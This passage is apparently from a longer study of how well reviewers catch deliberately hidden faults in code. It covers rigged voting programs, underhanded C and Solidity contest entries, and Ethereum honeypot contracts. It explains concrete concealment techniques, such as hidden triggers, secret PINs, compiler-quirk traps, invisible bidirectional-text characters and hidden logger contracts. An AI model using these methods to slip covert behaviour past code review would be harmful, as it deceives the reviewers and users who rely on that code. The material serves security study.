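The students worked in pairs, first playing corrupt developers who had two weeks to rig the program without getting caught. Each pair then received the rigged programs of two other pairs and had one week to find the faults. The students knew the original program, but the university's honor code barred them from comparing the files directly, which would have revealed every change at once.

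Many students chose triggers that a tester was unlikely to reach. One pair added votes for a party only on voting terminals numbered above two, because they assumed a tester would set up two at most. Another pair's program started cheating only after a certain number of votes. These students identified the favored candidate by a number that Java calculates from the name, so that the name itself wouldn't appear in the code. Others let people vote without a valid PIN by entering a secret one. For these secret PINs, they used numbers such as 1776 that already appeared in the program for innocent reasons.

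One of the subtlest faults was in the vote counting, which looks up each candidate's total by name. One pair rewrote the functions that compare candidates so that two counted as the same person if the first one's name was the beginning of the second's. If a Rob and a Robert had run against each other, one would have received the votes for both and the other would have been missing from the results. Most test elections would not include two such names.

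Two pairs of inspectors examined each program. Neither pair found one of the faults, an extra setting that let whoever started a voting terminal cut it off from the console that checks PINs. At least one pair found each of the other faults, and both pairs found about two-thirds of all the faults. The inspectors noticed some faults but misjudged their effects. One of these involved the candidates' names, although that fault had a bug of its own that may have made it harder to understand.

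Bannet and colleagues don't give the total number of faults or the hours that students spent, but they describe more than a dozen faults and thank twelve students. Their figures are enough for a rough detection rate. Both pairs found about two thirds of the faults, and only one pair found nearly all of the rest, so a typical pair found about

2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6

of the faults, or slightly less because of the one that everybody missed. That is roughly 80 percent, including the faults that inspectors found but misunderstood.

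If two pairs independently find 80 percent of faults each, both will find 64 percent and both will miss 4 percent. The students' results are close to this, which suggests that a second pair helped about as much as an independent reader should. A third or fourth pair might help less, since some faults may be hard for everyone, but the numbers are too small to tell.

The students had several advantages over professional auditors. They had seen the honest version, the code was clean and well commented, and the rules prohibited rewriting large parts of it. They had also just spent two weeks hiding faults in the same program. But they had other courses and couldn't work on the task full-time. Every program they inspected was rigged, so the exercise provides no false alarm rate.

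### The Pvote review

Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner used Yee's Pvote, a more carefully written program in Python. Its developers had tried to make it as secure and easy to verify as they could. Yee and Wagner then added a bug and asked reviewers to find it. Wagner explains in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) that they wanted to see how well code review works when the original program wasn't designed to conceal anything.

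They chose a bug that would survive the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast some ballots, typically with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals. They told the reviewers that a particular stretch of 100 lines contained at least one bug. The reviewers also had a detailed written argument that the unmodified program should be free of bugs.

Since the exercise was about dishonest insiders, Yee and Wagner warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could have checked for themselves, such as how a Python feature works or what the program does when it runs. But the reviewers couldn't rely on Yee and Wagner's word that a piece of code was harmless.

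Wagner's account invited other people to try the puzzle. It omits how many reviewers found the bug and how long they took, so it gives no detection rate to compare with the students' 80 percent. The reviewers also knew that a bug existed and which 100 lines contained it. Few reviewers of ordinary software know even that a bug exists, so a perfect score under these conditions would be weak evidence of their chances of finding one.

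Yee also worked on a review of a commercial voting system made by Sequoia. Matt Blaze, whose group carried it out, recalls that they had less than two months to review over 800,000 lines of code. If Blaze and the seven colleagues he names had divided up the code so that one person read each line, each would have had to read more than 1,600 lines a day without a day off. Each pair of students at Rice had a week to inspect two programs, which came to fewer than 600 lines a day per pair.

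At the students' pace, one pair would need about four years to read the Sequoia code once. Another commercial system, Diebold's, had over 50,000 lines and would take them about three months. Bannet and colleagues cite an employee of a company that reviewed the Diebold code, who said that malicious code hidden in it would have a 99.9 percent chance of escaping detection. That was an opinion, not an experimental result, but there is good reason to expect detection rates to fall as programs grow. A program with 25 times as many lines has about 625 times as many pairs of lines that could affect each other. Most pairs don't, but faults like the one in Åkesson's warhead detector come from such a connection, between two files that are each correct on their own.

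### Simple checks on the 2004 vote counters

Wheeler wanted to know whether reviewers could catch underhanded code if they didn't rely on reading alone. He used Horn's contest because its website had every program the judges scored, whereas the Underhanded C Contest published only some of its entries. One of Horn's programs turned out to contain no fault, which left 40. Nine were in the category for programs that miscount on a particular date, and the other 31 could miscount on any day.

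Wheeler selected five checks. In the table, the last column counts the entries that he marked as caught in his appendix.

| Check | What it catches | Entries caught |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on extra warnings in gcc, a common C compiler | Common mistakes, such as `=` in place of `==` | 15 |
| Restrict the use of macros | Names that the compiler replaces with misleading text | 9 |
| Forbid the letters l and O as names | Letters that look like the digits 1 and 0 | 8 |
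| Run the program with AddressSanitizer, a memory checker | Reading or writing outside the proper area of memory | 5 |
| Color and reformat the comments | Working code that looks like a comment | 2 |

The checks caught 30 of the 40 entries, some of which failed more than one check. Wheeler counted a compiler warning only if it pointed directly to the planted fault. But he didn't run the memory checker on every program, and nobody had built a tool to enforce the rule about letters, so he worked out what those checks would have found. Compiler warnings account for 15 of the 30 entries, and the other 15 depend on his judgment.

 

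Wheeler would have caught one more entry if not for a defect in gcc. Kristian Nielsen indented his program so that a line inside a loop seemed to come after the loop. The compiler has a warning for this, but it failed to appear, and Wheeler reported the defect to the warning's developer. He thought that six more entries would look suspicious to a reviewer even if the reviewer couldn't find the fault. One, for example, came with an obviously scrambled compile script.

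Three entries passed all five checks without looking suspicious. Jared Sohn's program was supposed to accept either a small or a capital n as a vote for Ralph Nader, but the condition tests for the small letter twice:

```
((Vote == 'n') || (Vote == 'n'))
```

A capital N therefore counts as a vote for "Other". Matthew Russotto's program fills in a table called `Tallymap`, which assigns each letter to a candidate, but the loop takes its length from a different array, `Tally`, and stops after a few entries. Robert Seace's program passes a list of large numbers to a function that treats it as a list of single bytes. A similar type confusion won Åkesson the 2015 contest.

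The faults in all three programs were the hardest to catch by inspecting the code but comparatively easy to catch by running it, because the programs can miscount on any day. Wheeler notes that good tests could expose every program of that kind. A tester would only have to type a capital N to catch Sohn's. The nine date-specific programs are much harder to test, but the checks caught seven of them, and Wheeler considered the other two suspicious.

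The 75 percent is still a generous estimate. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose the checks after studying the entries, and he aimed only to show that simple checks can work. The programmers also had little reason to evade them. An attacker who knows which compiler a reviewer uses can turn on the same warnings and revise the program until they stop, so Wheeler recommends keeping the details of some checks secret. His checks also do not address faults in a program's underlying method. He found that many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, a separate event for encryption software, relied on technical weaknesses that only a specialist would probably recognize.

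Wheeler didn't measure a false alarm rate either. The compiler produced many other warnings about the entries, mostly about ordinary sloppiness such as printing a number in the wrong format. He ignored these because a developer could fix all of them and leave the planted fault in place. A reviewer who didn't already know what the planted fault was would have had to investigate each one. Wheeler also cites Les Hatton, who applied a well-known set of rules for safety-critical C programs to real code and judged the ratio of real problems to false alarms "unacceptably low".

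### Readers who don't expect a fault

Wheeler found some of the faults hard to locate, even though he knew that the programs were malicious and had a short explanation of each from the contest's website. In four cases the explanation was wrong, misleading or about a fault that wasn't in the published code. The main cause of Ryan Cumings's miscount is a calculation that can only give 0 or 1, so every vote goes to one of the first two rows in the table of results. The website instead attributed the miscount to a swap between the letter O and the digit 0, which is elsewhere in the code. A reviewer may thus find something odd and stop before finding the main fault.

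Wheeler felt that he got better with practice, and he suggests training reviewers on examples of underhanded code. But he read the entries roughly from hardest to easiest, so the later ones may just have been easier. Experience can even be a handicap. Wheeler describes a Python program that exploits `//`, which starts a comment in several other languages but not in Python. His editor showed the difference in color, but he didn't notice it.

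Neither voting exercise included a comparison group of readers who had no warning, so they can't show how much the warning helped. But a simple calculation suggests why it should matter. Suppose that two readers each detect 80 percent of planted faults, and that both read a program and find nothing. One is a student at Rice, who knows that the program is rigged and has every reason to keep looking. The other is an ordinary reviewer, who thinks that one program in 1,000 is rigged. After an unsuccessful search, the reviewer should lower that estimate to about one in 5,000:

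(0.001 × 0.2) / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999) ≈ 0.0002

The reviewer can reasonably stop there, so the student will tend to spend longer on the program and find more, even if the two are equally skilled. An ordinary reviewer who finds a fault like Sohn's is also likely to fix it as a typo without wondering what else the author has done.

A player in a program game has more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary code reviewer, because the opponent can gain by defecting against a cooperator. But unlike the students, who knew there was planted code to find, the player doesn't know whether the program hides a defection branch. The students' detection rate is therefore probably higher than that of a player who reads a program of similar length with similar care.

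The 2003 attempt to plant code in the Linux kernel, in which the attacker used a single equals sign in place of two, is a rare case in which the developers had no warning. According to Bannet and colleagues, the developers discovered the change because it had not gone through the proper channels. A similar change from a trusted developer would not have raised the same alarm. Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that someone will read it closely enough. Bannet and colleagues mention Sendmail, a widely used open-source email program in which people were still finding security holes after nearly 20 years.

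Bannet and colleagues concluded that inspection alone was too unreliable to protect an election. They recommended that voting machines print each vote on paper so that voters could check it and officials could count the printouts by hand. The hand count would be correct even if every inspector had missed a fault in the software.

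## Ethereum honeypots, 2017 to 2018: contracts that trap would-be thieves

Like the inspectors in the voting exercises, the people who read honeypot contracts were looking for faults, but they also staked their own money on what they found. By 2017 people had good reason to search Ethereum for faulty contracts. *The Art of The Scam* (Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) puts the combined losses from the 2016 attack on The DAO, an investment fund, and the 2017 attack on the Parity wallet at over $400 million. Researchers responded with tools that scan contracts for weaknesses, and thieves could use the same tools to choose targets. Some programmers then began to write contracts for the thieves to find.

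### Bait, payment and withdrawal

A honeypot works in three phases. First, its author deploys a contract with an apparent flaw and deposits some ether, Ethereum's currency, as bait. A reader of the contract then notices the flaw and sends the amount that seems necessary to exploit it, but the attempt fails and the money stays in the contract. Finally, the author withdraws the bait and the victim's payment. Anyone with an Ethereum account can set this up, because it takes only the bait and the fee for deploying a contract.

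If a contract stops with an error, Ethereum undoes everything in that transaction, including any payment. A honeypot must therefore either accept the payment and finish normally while returning little or nothing, or take the payment in one transaction and block or divert the withdrawal in a later one.

A honeypot relies on readers to stop looking once they find the apparent flaw. Ivanov, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Targeting the Weakest Link*, attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to reject evidence against something one already believes. They argue that even experienced hackers overlook the trap once convinced that a contract is vulnerable. The bait also goes to whoever takes it first, so a reader who stops to check the contract carefully risks losing it.

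According to *Smart Contract Honeypots for Profit (and probably Fun)*, the abstract of a 2018 talk at the security conference ToorCon, honeypots almost always look like a beginner's work. This makes the bait believable, because a reader who takes the author for a beginner won't expect a second, cleverer mechanism. In the Underhanded C Contest, an amateurish style gave the programmer an excuse after someone found the fault. A honeypot author has less need of an excuse, because the victim has already lost the money by the time they discover the trap.

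Torres and colleagues collected 24 honeypots from public sources and identified eight techniques. They grouped the techniques by what misleads the reader: the Ethereum virtual machine that runs the bytecode, the Solidity compiler or the Etherscan website. They simplified their examples and assumed that each honeypot's creator had some way to get the money out.

### The virtual machine

The only technique in this group is *balance disorder*, which takes just a few lines:

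```
function multiplicate(address adr) payable {
    if (msg.value >= this.balance)
        adr.transfer(this.balance + msg.value);
}
```

The word `payable` means that users can send money when they call the function. The amount they send is `msg.value`, and `this.balance` is the money in the contract. If the contract holds 1 ether, the code seems to let a user send 1 ether and get 2 back.

But Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before it runs the function. If the contract held B before the call and the user sends v, the function compares v with B + v. The condition

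v ≥ B + v

is true only if B is zero, when there is no bait to win. (Even then the contract would try to pay out 2v while holding only v, and the transfer would fail.) With any bait in the contract, the function ends without an error and keeps the payment, however much the user sends. The sum in the last line is there to mislead. It suggests that the payment isn't yet part of the balance.

A reader who knows the rule can quickly see the trap, and anyone else could still discover it by running a copy of the contract on a test network, where ether is worthless.

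### The compiler

Four techniques exploit something that the Solidity compiler does, or did, with source code that looks normal. The example of an *uninitialised struct* is a guessing game:

```
contract GuessNumber {
    uint private randomNumber = uint256(keccak256(now)) % 10 + 1;
    uint public lastPlayed;
    uint public minBet = 0.1 ether;

    struct GuessHistory {
        address player;
        uint256 number;
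    }

    function guessNumber(uint256 _number) payable {
        require(msg.value >= minBet && _number <= 10);
        GuessHistory guessHistory;
        guessHistory.player = msg.sender;
        guessHistory.number = _number;
        if (_number == randomNumber)
            msg.sender.transfer(this.balance);
        lastPlayed = now;
    }
}
```

The contract picks a number from 1 to 10 and pays its whole balance to a player who bets at least 0.1 ether and guesses the number. The number is marked `private` as bait. Everyone can read the data on a blockchain, though a beginner might think that `private` keeps the number secret. A reader who knows the data is public looks up the number, finds, say, 7, and bets on it.

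The trap is in the line `GuessHistory guessHistory;`, which declares a struct, a group of variables under one name. The struct seems to keep a record of the player and the guess. The line doesn't assign it a place in the contract's storage, so the compiler puts it at the beginning, where the contract's own variables already are. Writing `player` therefore overwrites `randomNumber` with the player's address, and writing `number` overwrites `lastPlayed` with the guess.

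The next line compares the guess of 7 with an address, which is a number of up to 160 bits. Because the function rejects guesses above 10, the player could win only if the address equaled a number from 0 to 10, and the chance of that for a random address is about one in 10^47.

The last line of the function also erases some of the evidence, because it overwrites the misplaced guess by setting `lastPlayed` to the current time. HackerNoon's *The Sneakiest Ethereum "Scam" (honeypot) Ever* describes a real honeypot that also drew a new secret number after each bet, so that the next reader would find nothing unusual in storage.

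In an *inheritance disorder* honeypot, one contract inherits code from another, and both declare a variable called `owner`. In the example, anyone who pays `KingOfTheHill` more than the current jackpot appears to become the owner, and only the owner can withdraw the money. But the compiler treats the two variables as separate. The payment changes one, while the withdrawal function checks the other, which still holds the contract author's address. HackerNoon's *Hacking the Hackers* says a would-be hacker in a rush could easily miss the second declaration in a similar contract.

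*Skip empty string literal* is named after a compiler bug. The example, `DividendDistributorv3`, seems to let investors withdraw more than they put in. Its withdrawal function passes four values to a second function: the amount, an empty string, the investor's address and the owner's address. The faulty compiler left out the empty string and moved the later values forward by one place. This put the owner's address where the investor's should have been, so the money went to the owner, even though nothing in the source code showed that it would.

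*Type deduction overflow* relies on the keyword `var`, which told the compiler to choose a variable's type from its first value. In `For_Test`, a loop counter starts at 0, so the compiler picks the smallest type, which only holds values up to 255. The loop is supposed to count up to twice the user's payment in wei, the smallest unit of ether, and then pay out that amount. There are 10^18 wei in an ether, so the counter can never get that far. When the counter wraps around to zero, the loop stops, and the user gets at most 255 wei after paying more than 0.1 ether.

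### The Etherscan website

The remaining three techniques exploit the gap between a contract and what Etherscan shows of it. *Hidden state update* was by far the most common of all eight. In the example, `Gift_1_ETH`, whoever knows a password can take the balance:

```
bool passHasBeenSet = false;

function SetPass(bytes32 hash) payable {
    if (!passHasBeenSet && (msg.value >= 1 ether))
        hashPass = hash;
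}
function GetGift(bytes pass) returns (bytes32) {
    if (hashPass == sha3(pass))
        msg.sender.transfer(this.balance);
    return sha3(pass);
}
function PassHasBeenSet(bytes32 hash) {
    if (hash == hashPass) passHasBeenSet = true;
}
```

The contract stores a hash of the password, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. `SetPass` lets anyone who pays 1 ether replace the stored hash while `passHasBeenSet` is still false. The author seems to have forgotten to lock the password by calling `PassHasBeenSet`. If so, a reader could choose a new password, pay 1 ether to store its hash and collect everything with `GetGift`.

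To see whether anyone has locked the password, readers look through the contract's transactions on Etherscan. The site also listed calls between contracts, but not those that transferred no money. The author can therefore hide the lock by making the call from a second contract and sending no money with it. The victim's call to `SetPass` then fails the first condition, so the hash stays unchanged and the victim loses 1 ether.

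The victim in this case understands every line of the code and is wrong only about the current value of one variable, which a more careful reader could get directly from the blockchain. Understanding a program that keeps data between runs therefore requires knowing the stored data as well as the code.

The *straw man contract* imitates a famous weakness called reentrancy. The example is a small bank, and these are its important lines:

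```
function Private_Bank(address _log) {
    TransferLog = Log(_log);
}
function CashOut(uint _am) {
    if (_am <= balances[msg.sender]) {
        if (msg.sender.call.value(_am)()) {
            balances[msg.sender] -= _am;
            TransferLog.AddMessage("CashOut");
        }
    }
}
```

`CashOut` sends the money before it reduces the customer's balance. If the customer is a contract, receiving money can trigger code that calls `CashOut` again. Suppose a thief has deposited 1 ether and the bank holds another 10. When the second call runs, the thief's recorded balance is still 1 ether, so the bank pays again. The thief can repeat this until the bank is empty.

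After each payment, however, the bank calls `AddMessage` on a separate contract that is supposed to keep a log. When deploying the bank, the honeypot's creator gave it the address of a different contract from the harmless logger whose source appears on the Etherscan page. The two have the same interface, and a reader naturally assumes that the bank uses the harmless one. The hidden contract accepts the message "Deposit" but stops with an error on "CashOut" unless the creator is withdrawing. The error undoes all the thief's withdrawals and leaves the earlier deposit in the bank. An honest customer who tried to withdraw would also lose the deposit.

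Etherscan's check can't catch this, because the published source does compile to the bank's bytecode. As in Åkesson's warhead detector, the deception is in how the pieces connect. Torres and colleagues also describe a variant in which the bank hands control to the author's second contract just before paying. The second contract replaces the customer's address with the author's, so the author receives the money.

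*Hidden transfer* is the crudest technique. Etherscan used to show source code in a box that cut off long lines, so readers had to scroll sideways to see the rest. In `TestToken`, one line begins with a harmless check, followed by a long run of spaces and then the trap. The visible code seems to let a user withdraw the whole balance, but the hidden code pays it to the owner and stops with an error for everyone else.

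Anyone who copied the source from the page to try it out would have copied the hidden code as well, so the author added a trigger:

```
if (block.number > 5040270) { ... }
```

The block number counts the batches of transactions that a blockchain has recorded so far. *The Art of The Scam* explains that the test networks had lower block numbers than the main network. The condition was therefore false on a test network, so the program skipped the trap and paid out everything, while on the main network it kept the money. A cautious reader who tried the contract on a test network first would have become more confident that it paid out.

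### What happened to 282 honeypots

Torres and colleagues used their detection tool, HoneyBadger, to search contracts deployed up to October 2018, and confirmed 282 distinct honeypots by reading the source code. The first dated from January 2017. February 2018 was the busiest month, with 66 new ones. At least 53 authors deployed more than one honeypot, and most of them reused a single type.

Torres and colleagues identified the victims from the transactions. They labeled an address as an attacker if it created the honeypot, was the first to send ether to it, or received more from the honeypot than it paid in. Any other address that paid in more than it got back was a victim. They called a honeypot successful if it had at least one victim. A honeypot with no victims was labeled aborted if its balance was zero and active if it still held ether.

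By these rules, honeypots trapped 240 addresses. About 37 percent of the honeypots succeeded, 54 percent were aborted and 10 percent were still active. The table's first three columns of figures come from counts in the slides that Torres and colleagues presented with the paper. The fourth is their estimate of the honeypot creators' profits, and the last is a later recount of the losses.

| Technique | Confirmed honeypots | Successful | Success rate | Profit (ether) | Recounted losses (ether) |
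|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance disorder | 20 | 7 | 35% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Inheritance disorder | 41 | 17 | 41% | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Skip empty string literal | 9 | 7 | 78% | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Type deduction overflow | 4 | 1 | 25% | none | almost none |
| Uninitialised struct | 32 | 11 | 34% | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Hidden state update | 134 | 49 | 37% | 171.2 | 59.9 |
| Hidden transfer | 12 | 3 | 25% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
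| Straw man contract | 30 | 8 | 27% | 47.4 | 7.7 |
| All | 282 | 103 | 37% | 257.3 | 105.1 |

The paper gives success rates of 33 to 78 percent, with hidden transfer as the least successful technique. The 33 percent seems to come from mistakenly dividing the 3 successful contracts by the 9 aborted ones, since 3 out of all 12 is 25 percent. The highest rate comes from only nine contracts, so it is weak evidence that a compiler bug fools more readers than the other tricks.

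These rates don't measure the share of readers who were fooled, because someone who studied a honeypot, saw the trap and moved on usually left no trace on the blockchain. Nobody knows how many readers there were for each of the 240 victims. The labels are also approximate. If an author paid in from a second account to make the contract look busy, that account could count as a victim. A reader who beat the trap and took the money offered as bait would count as an attacker.

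In *Ethereum Contract Honeypot Risk Analysis*, Ishimaki and Omote (2022) examined 172 contracts that used three of the techniques and found that 112 had trapped nobody. Often no one had tried them, or users had tested them first with a payment of zero. In some hidden state update contracts, the contract's creator had forgotten to set the trap or didn't know how, and a user withdrew the money left as bait.

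Honeypots that caught someone usually did so quickly. About 55 percent of first exploitation attempts came within 24 hours of deployment, and the fastest took 7 minutes and 37 seconds. The median was 16 hours, but a few slow cases, including one of 142 days, raised the average to 9 days. Torres and colleagues infer that users prefer new contracts and that honeypots become less effective with age. The pattern may also be partly due to honeypot creators, many of whom gave up and withdrew the bait within days, leaving fewer old honeypots to fall for.

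Of the successful honeypots, 71 percent trapped a single victim. One trapped 97, and the others averaged about one and a half each. Torres and colleagues think that users check earlier transactions before they pay, and would notice that someone else had paid in and received nothing. But most honeypot creators also emptied the contract within a day of the first victim, which left little time for a second. Eight addresses lost money to more than one honeypot, and one of them lost money to four.

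Etherscan lets users comment on contracts, and 87 of the 282 honeypots had comments, mostly warnings. Of those 87 honeypots, 16 had trapped someone before the first comment, and only 4 of the other 71 trapped anyone afterwards. This suggests that public warnings protected later readers better than their own inspection did, although 21 creators withdrew their funds after the comment, which gave their honeypots less time to catch anyone.

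### How much the authors earned

Torres and colleagues calculated profit as the ether honeypot creators received, minus what they spent and the transaction fees. The total was 257.25 ether, worth $90,118 at the exchange rates on the days they withdrew it, or about $320 per honeypot. Ether's price changed so much that the largest profit in ether, 11.96, was worth only about $500, while another creator made $2,609 from 3.11 ether.

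Ishimaki and Omote reexamined the transactions of 323 contracts that HoneyBadger had flagged and counted 177 losses, totaling only about 105 ether. The two studies roughly agree on most techniques, and nearly all the difference comes from hidden state update and straw man contracts.

The original figures for these two techniques look too high. Dividing the total profit from hidden state update by the average profit gives about 119 profitable cases, but only 49 of those honeypots had a victim. Some of the profit may therefore be bait that the honeypots' creators recovered. Ishimaki and Omote don't discuss the discrepancy, so the $90,000 figure is uncertain.

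Torres and colleagues call their totals lower bounds because HoneyBadger searches for eight known techniques and misses any others. The count of 282 also excludes flagged contracts without published source code and exact copies of the same bytecode. Later, Ishimaki and Omote found nine honeypots that the tool had missed, three of which had taken a total of 3.07 ether, and Norouzi's *The Greed Trap* reports techniques beyond the original eight. The numbers of honeypots and victims were therefore probably higher than the paper's totals, even if the profit from the 282 was lower.

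### Thieves and lottery players

Not every victim was trying to steal. Torres and colleagues point out that someone who attempts a reentrancy attack must understand the weakness and prepare a contract to exploit it, which clearly shows bad intent. But a person who bets on a guessing game may believe it is a fair lottery. The motives of honeypot creators can also be ambiguous, since they could claim they only wanted to punish would-be thieves.

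Of the 172 contracts that Ishimaki and Omote examined closely, 124 looked like games and 48 looked like ordinary contracts with a weakness. The two researchers warn that honest users may therefore have lost money as well.

The transactions don't show how many victims had read the code. In `GuessNumber`, a cheat who looks up the secret number and bets on 7 sends the same transaction as a gambler whose lucky number is 7, and both lose for the same reason. The cheat read the contract and missed the trap, but the gambler may have trusted a description without looking at the source. Some of the 240 victims may have been like the gambler, and their losses wouldn't show how well honeypots fool people who read the code.

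### Which tricks still work

Four of the eight techniques relied on compiler behavior that Solidity's developers have since changed. They fixed the bug with the empty text in version 0.4.12, according to Solidity's list of known bugs. In March 2018, Solidity (2018) announced that version 0.5.0 would reject the declaration behind the uninitialised struct because it could severely corrupt a contract's storage. The current Solidity documentation confirms this change and says the same version removed `var`, which ended type deduction overflow. According to the release notes for version 0.6.0, a contract can no longer declare a variable with the same name as a visible one in a contract it inherits from, so the double `owner` doesn't compile either.

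These changes protect readers only if the author uses a recent compiler. An author can still set one of the old traps by choosing an old version, although a careful reader might find that suspicious in a new contract.

Balance disorder still works, because Ethereum credits a payment to the contract before running the function. An author only has to write `address(this).balance` instead of `this.balance`. The straw man contract also needs no outdated feature, since a contract can still call another one at any address its author supplies. A reader has to look up that address and check what is there.

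Etherscan no longer uses the text box that made hidden transfer possible, but the filter behind hidden state update remains, at least in the site's interface for programmers. Etherscan's *Get Internal Transactions by Transaction Hash* specifies that results include only internal transactions with a value above zero, so a call that sends no money still doesn't show up there.

The old honeypots remain on the blockchain, and some still hold bait. Ishimaki and Omote found six more payments into them after May 2019. In May 2022, one user lost at least 0.1 ether to an uninitialised struct honeypot and five days later tried a hidden state update honeypot with a single wei. The next day, another user paid 1 ether into the same contract, then another 1.000001 ether six minutes later.

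## Contracts written to fool auditors and trading bots, 2017 to 2024

Honeypot authors wrote contracts to fool thieves in a hurry. Other programmers have written contracts to fool auditors, who read source code line by line, and trading bots, which mostly analyze a contract's behavior rather than its source.

The contracts written to fool auditors come mainly from the Underhanded Solidity Contest. Nick Johnson, an Ethereum developer, started it in 2017 and modeled it on Craver's C contest. The Solidity team revived it in 2020. The team's contest site, Solidity (2024), lists the themes and winners.

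| Year | Theme | Qualifying entries | Winner | Source of the hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Coin offerings | – | Martin Swende | A compiler quirk with arrays of variable length |
| 2020 | Upgrade mechanisms | 16 | Robert M C Forster | Invisible characters that change the direction of text |
| 2022 | Decentralized exchanges | 18 of 19 | Tynan Richards | The order in which a program runs two functions |
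| 2024 | Transient storage | 4 of 8 | Gerard Persoon | A difference between blockchains |

*Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest* (Stalder, 2017) reproduces Johnson's call for entries. Johnson kept Craver's preference for short, clean programs and for faults that could pass as honest errors. He warned that judges would especially distrust inline assembly (low-level instructions) used without a clear reason, and requests for a particular compiler version. The warning about compiler versions discouraged entrants from using old compiler bugs, which some honeypot authors used. A misleading variable name was worth as much as a flaw in the language, because "the goal is simply to pass inspection by a human."

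### Money that arrives before the contract

The 2017 theme was the initial coin offering, in which a project raises money by selling newly created tokens. Investors had begun to ask for contracts that release the money gradually. Entrants had to write a sale-related contract that secretly enriched the project's creators.

Swende's winning entry relied on the compiler, as ConsenSys Diligence's *2nd Solidity Underhanded Contest* (2020) recounts. Richard Moore came second without any compiler quirk. He explains his contract in *Underhanded Solidity Contest Entry*. It sells one token for each ether and limits how fast the owner can withdraw the proceeds: 1 ether in the first week after the sale, 2 in the second, then 4, then 8. One line calculates the limit:

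```
uint256 maxAmount = (_totalSupply - this.balance + (1 ether));
```

Here `_totalSupply` is the number of tokens sold and `this.balance` is the ether in the contract. Each token sold for one ether, so the difference between the two should be the amount the owner has already withdrawn. A reader who checks that the contract issues tokens for all the ether it receives will conclude that the balance can never exceed the number of tokens.

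That conclusion overlooks ether that arrives before the contract exists. Anyone can work out in advance which address a new contract will have, and Ethereum lets people send money to an address that has no code yet. If the owner does this, no code runs and no tokens appear. In Moore's demonstration, the contract ends up with 92.84483 ether and only 89.70324 tokens, so the limit should be

89.70324 − 92.84483 + 1 = −2.14159

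A variable of type `uint256` can't hold a negative number, so in 2017 Solidity wrapped a negative result around to the top of the range, near 2^256, or about 10^77. The limit is then far larger than the balance, and the owner can take everything in the first withdrawal.

In his hints to the judges, Moore said the code was "actually correct (and safe)". Without the early payment, his own test script fails to drain the contract, so an auditor who deployed and tested a fresh copy would find nothing wrong. As with the hidden state update honeypots, the auditor also has to check what has happened on the blockchain.

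### Text that runs backwards

The Solidity team chose contract upgrades as the theme of the 2020 Underhanded Solidity Contest. Heintel (2020), in *The Underhanded Solidity Contest is back!*, explains that no feasible automatic check can confirm that new code still does what the old code was meant to do. Many projects therefore let a single account replace the code at will, which defeats the purpose of a decentralized system. Entrants had to design an upgrade mechanism that seemed to limit this power but secretly left one account in control.

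Solidity (2020) published the results with a judge's commentary on each winner. In Forster's program, the owner can propose new code, but it takes effect only after a month, so users have time to examine it. The only feature that the judge Christian Reitwiessner found suspicious was that the program stores the date as a month and a day instead of a single number.

Forster's trick uses Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers. Unicode includes invisible characters that switch the display between left-to-right and right-to-left, for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. Solidity rejected these characters in code but accepted them in comments. A comment can start with `/*` and end with `*/`, which is `/*` written backwards. Forster used this symmetry to extend the change of direction from a comment into the code beside it. Editors then displayed the day and month in the opposite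 order to how the compiler read them.

Suppose the owner proposes an upgrade on 2 October that should take effect on 2 November. Swapping the day and month changes the effective date to 11 February. If the contract compares only months and days, that date has already passed, so the owner doesn't have to wait.

Even a reader who knows Solidity perfectly could be misled, because the screen shows a different program from the one in the file. The trick also works in other languages. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) cites work by Boucher and Anderson, who call it Trojan Source and found that most compilers accept the direction characters in comments and quoted text. *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (2024), a literature review, lists the trick as a known weakness under the heading of misleading source code.

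Jaime Iglesias came second with a program that relies on a false comment. An admin is supposed to be able to upgrade a token contract only if a separate owner has agreed by setting a variable called `_optIn`. The contract stores this variable at a location given by a very long number. According to the comment, the number is the hash of a certain phrase minus 1, but it is actually the location of the token balance of an address known to the admin. When the admin sends tokens to that address, the balance changes from zero to a positive number, which the contract treats as the owner's consent. Moving the tokens away again withdraws the consent. An auditor could expose the trick by computing the hash, but one who trusts the comment has little reason to, since any hash looks like a random number.

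### A fault that eight judges missed

In 2022 entrants had to write a decentralized exchange, a contract that lets people trade tokens without a company in the middle. Solidity (2022) also required them to explain the fault in a separate file so the judges could first read the program without bias. In 2020 the explanation was in the same file as the general description.

Richards submitted an exchange in which users deposit pairs of tokens in a shared pool and other people trade against it. An admin takes a fee and can change it. To protect the depositors, the new fee is supposed to take effect only after seven days, so that anyone who dislikes it can leave. The function that changes the fee calls two others inside an event, a statement that writes a record to the blockchain's log. In simplified form:

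```
emit FeeChanged(retireOldAdminFee(), setNewAdminFee(newFee));
```

Nearly every programmer will read this from left to right. The contract first pays the admin what is due under the old fee and starts the seven-day wait, then records the new fee.

Solidity's documentation leaves the order of such calls unspecified. The compiler usually orders them from left to right, but it uses right to left for events with indexed arguments, which are values that people can search for in the log. The contract therefore sets the new fee first and then pays the admin at the new rate. The check that should enforce the delay has no effect, because the delay hasn't started yet. Richards also put no upper limit on the fee, so the admin can set it above 100 percent and empty the pool in one transaction.

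*Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022) names eight judges. One of them, Duncan Townsend, reports that nobody on the panel found the trick without the explanation. The judges did find seven lesser weaknesses, such as an unusual square root calculation and a lack of protection against bad prices. Any of these could have satisfied an auditor who was looking for something to report.

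The judges wanted a program that could persuade a careful developer to trust it with money, a higher standard than the "cursory examination" Craver had in mind in 2006. Eight specialists knew that the program contained a deliberate fault and had an incentive to find it, but all of them failed. This is stronger evidence than most anecdotes from the C contest, but it concerns one program that the judges picked out of 18 because its fault was so well hidden. The announcement gives no count of the other faults they found unaided.

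Townsend also wrote that a good unit test, which checks one small part of a program, would definitely have exposed the fault. So would a fuzzer, which runs a program on many generated inputs. The trick works only on people who read the code and rely on what they know of other languages.

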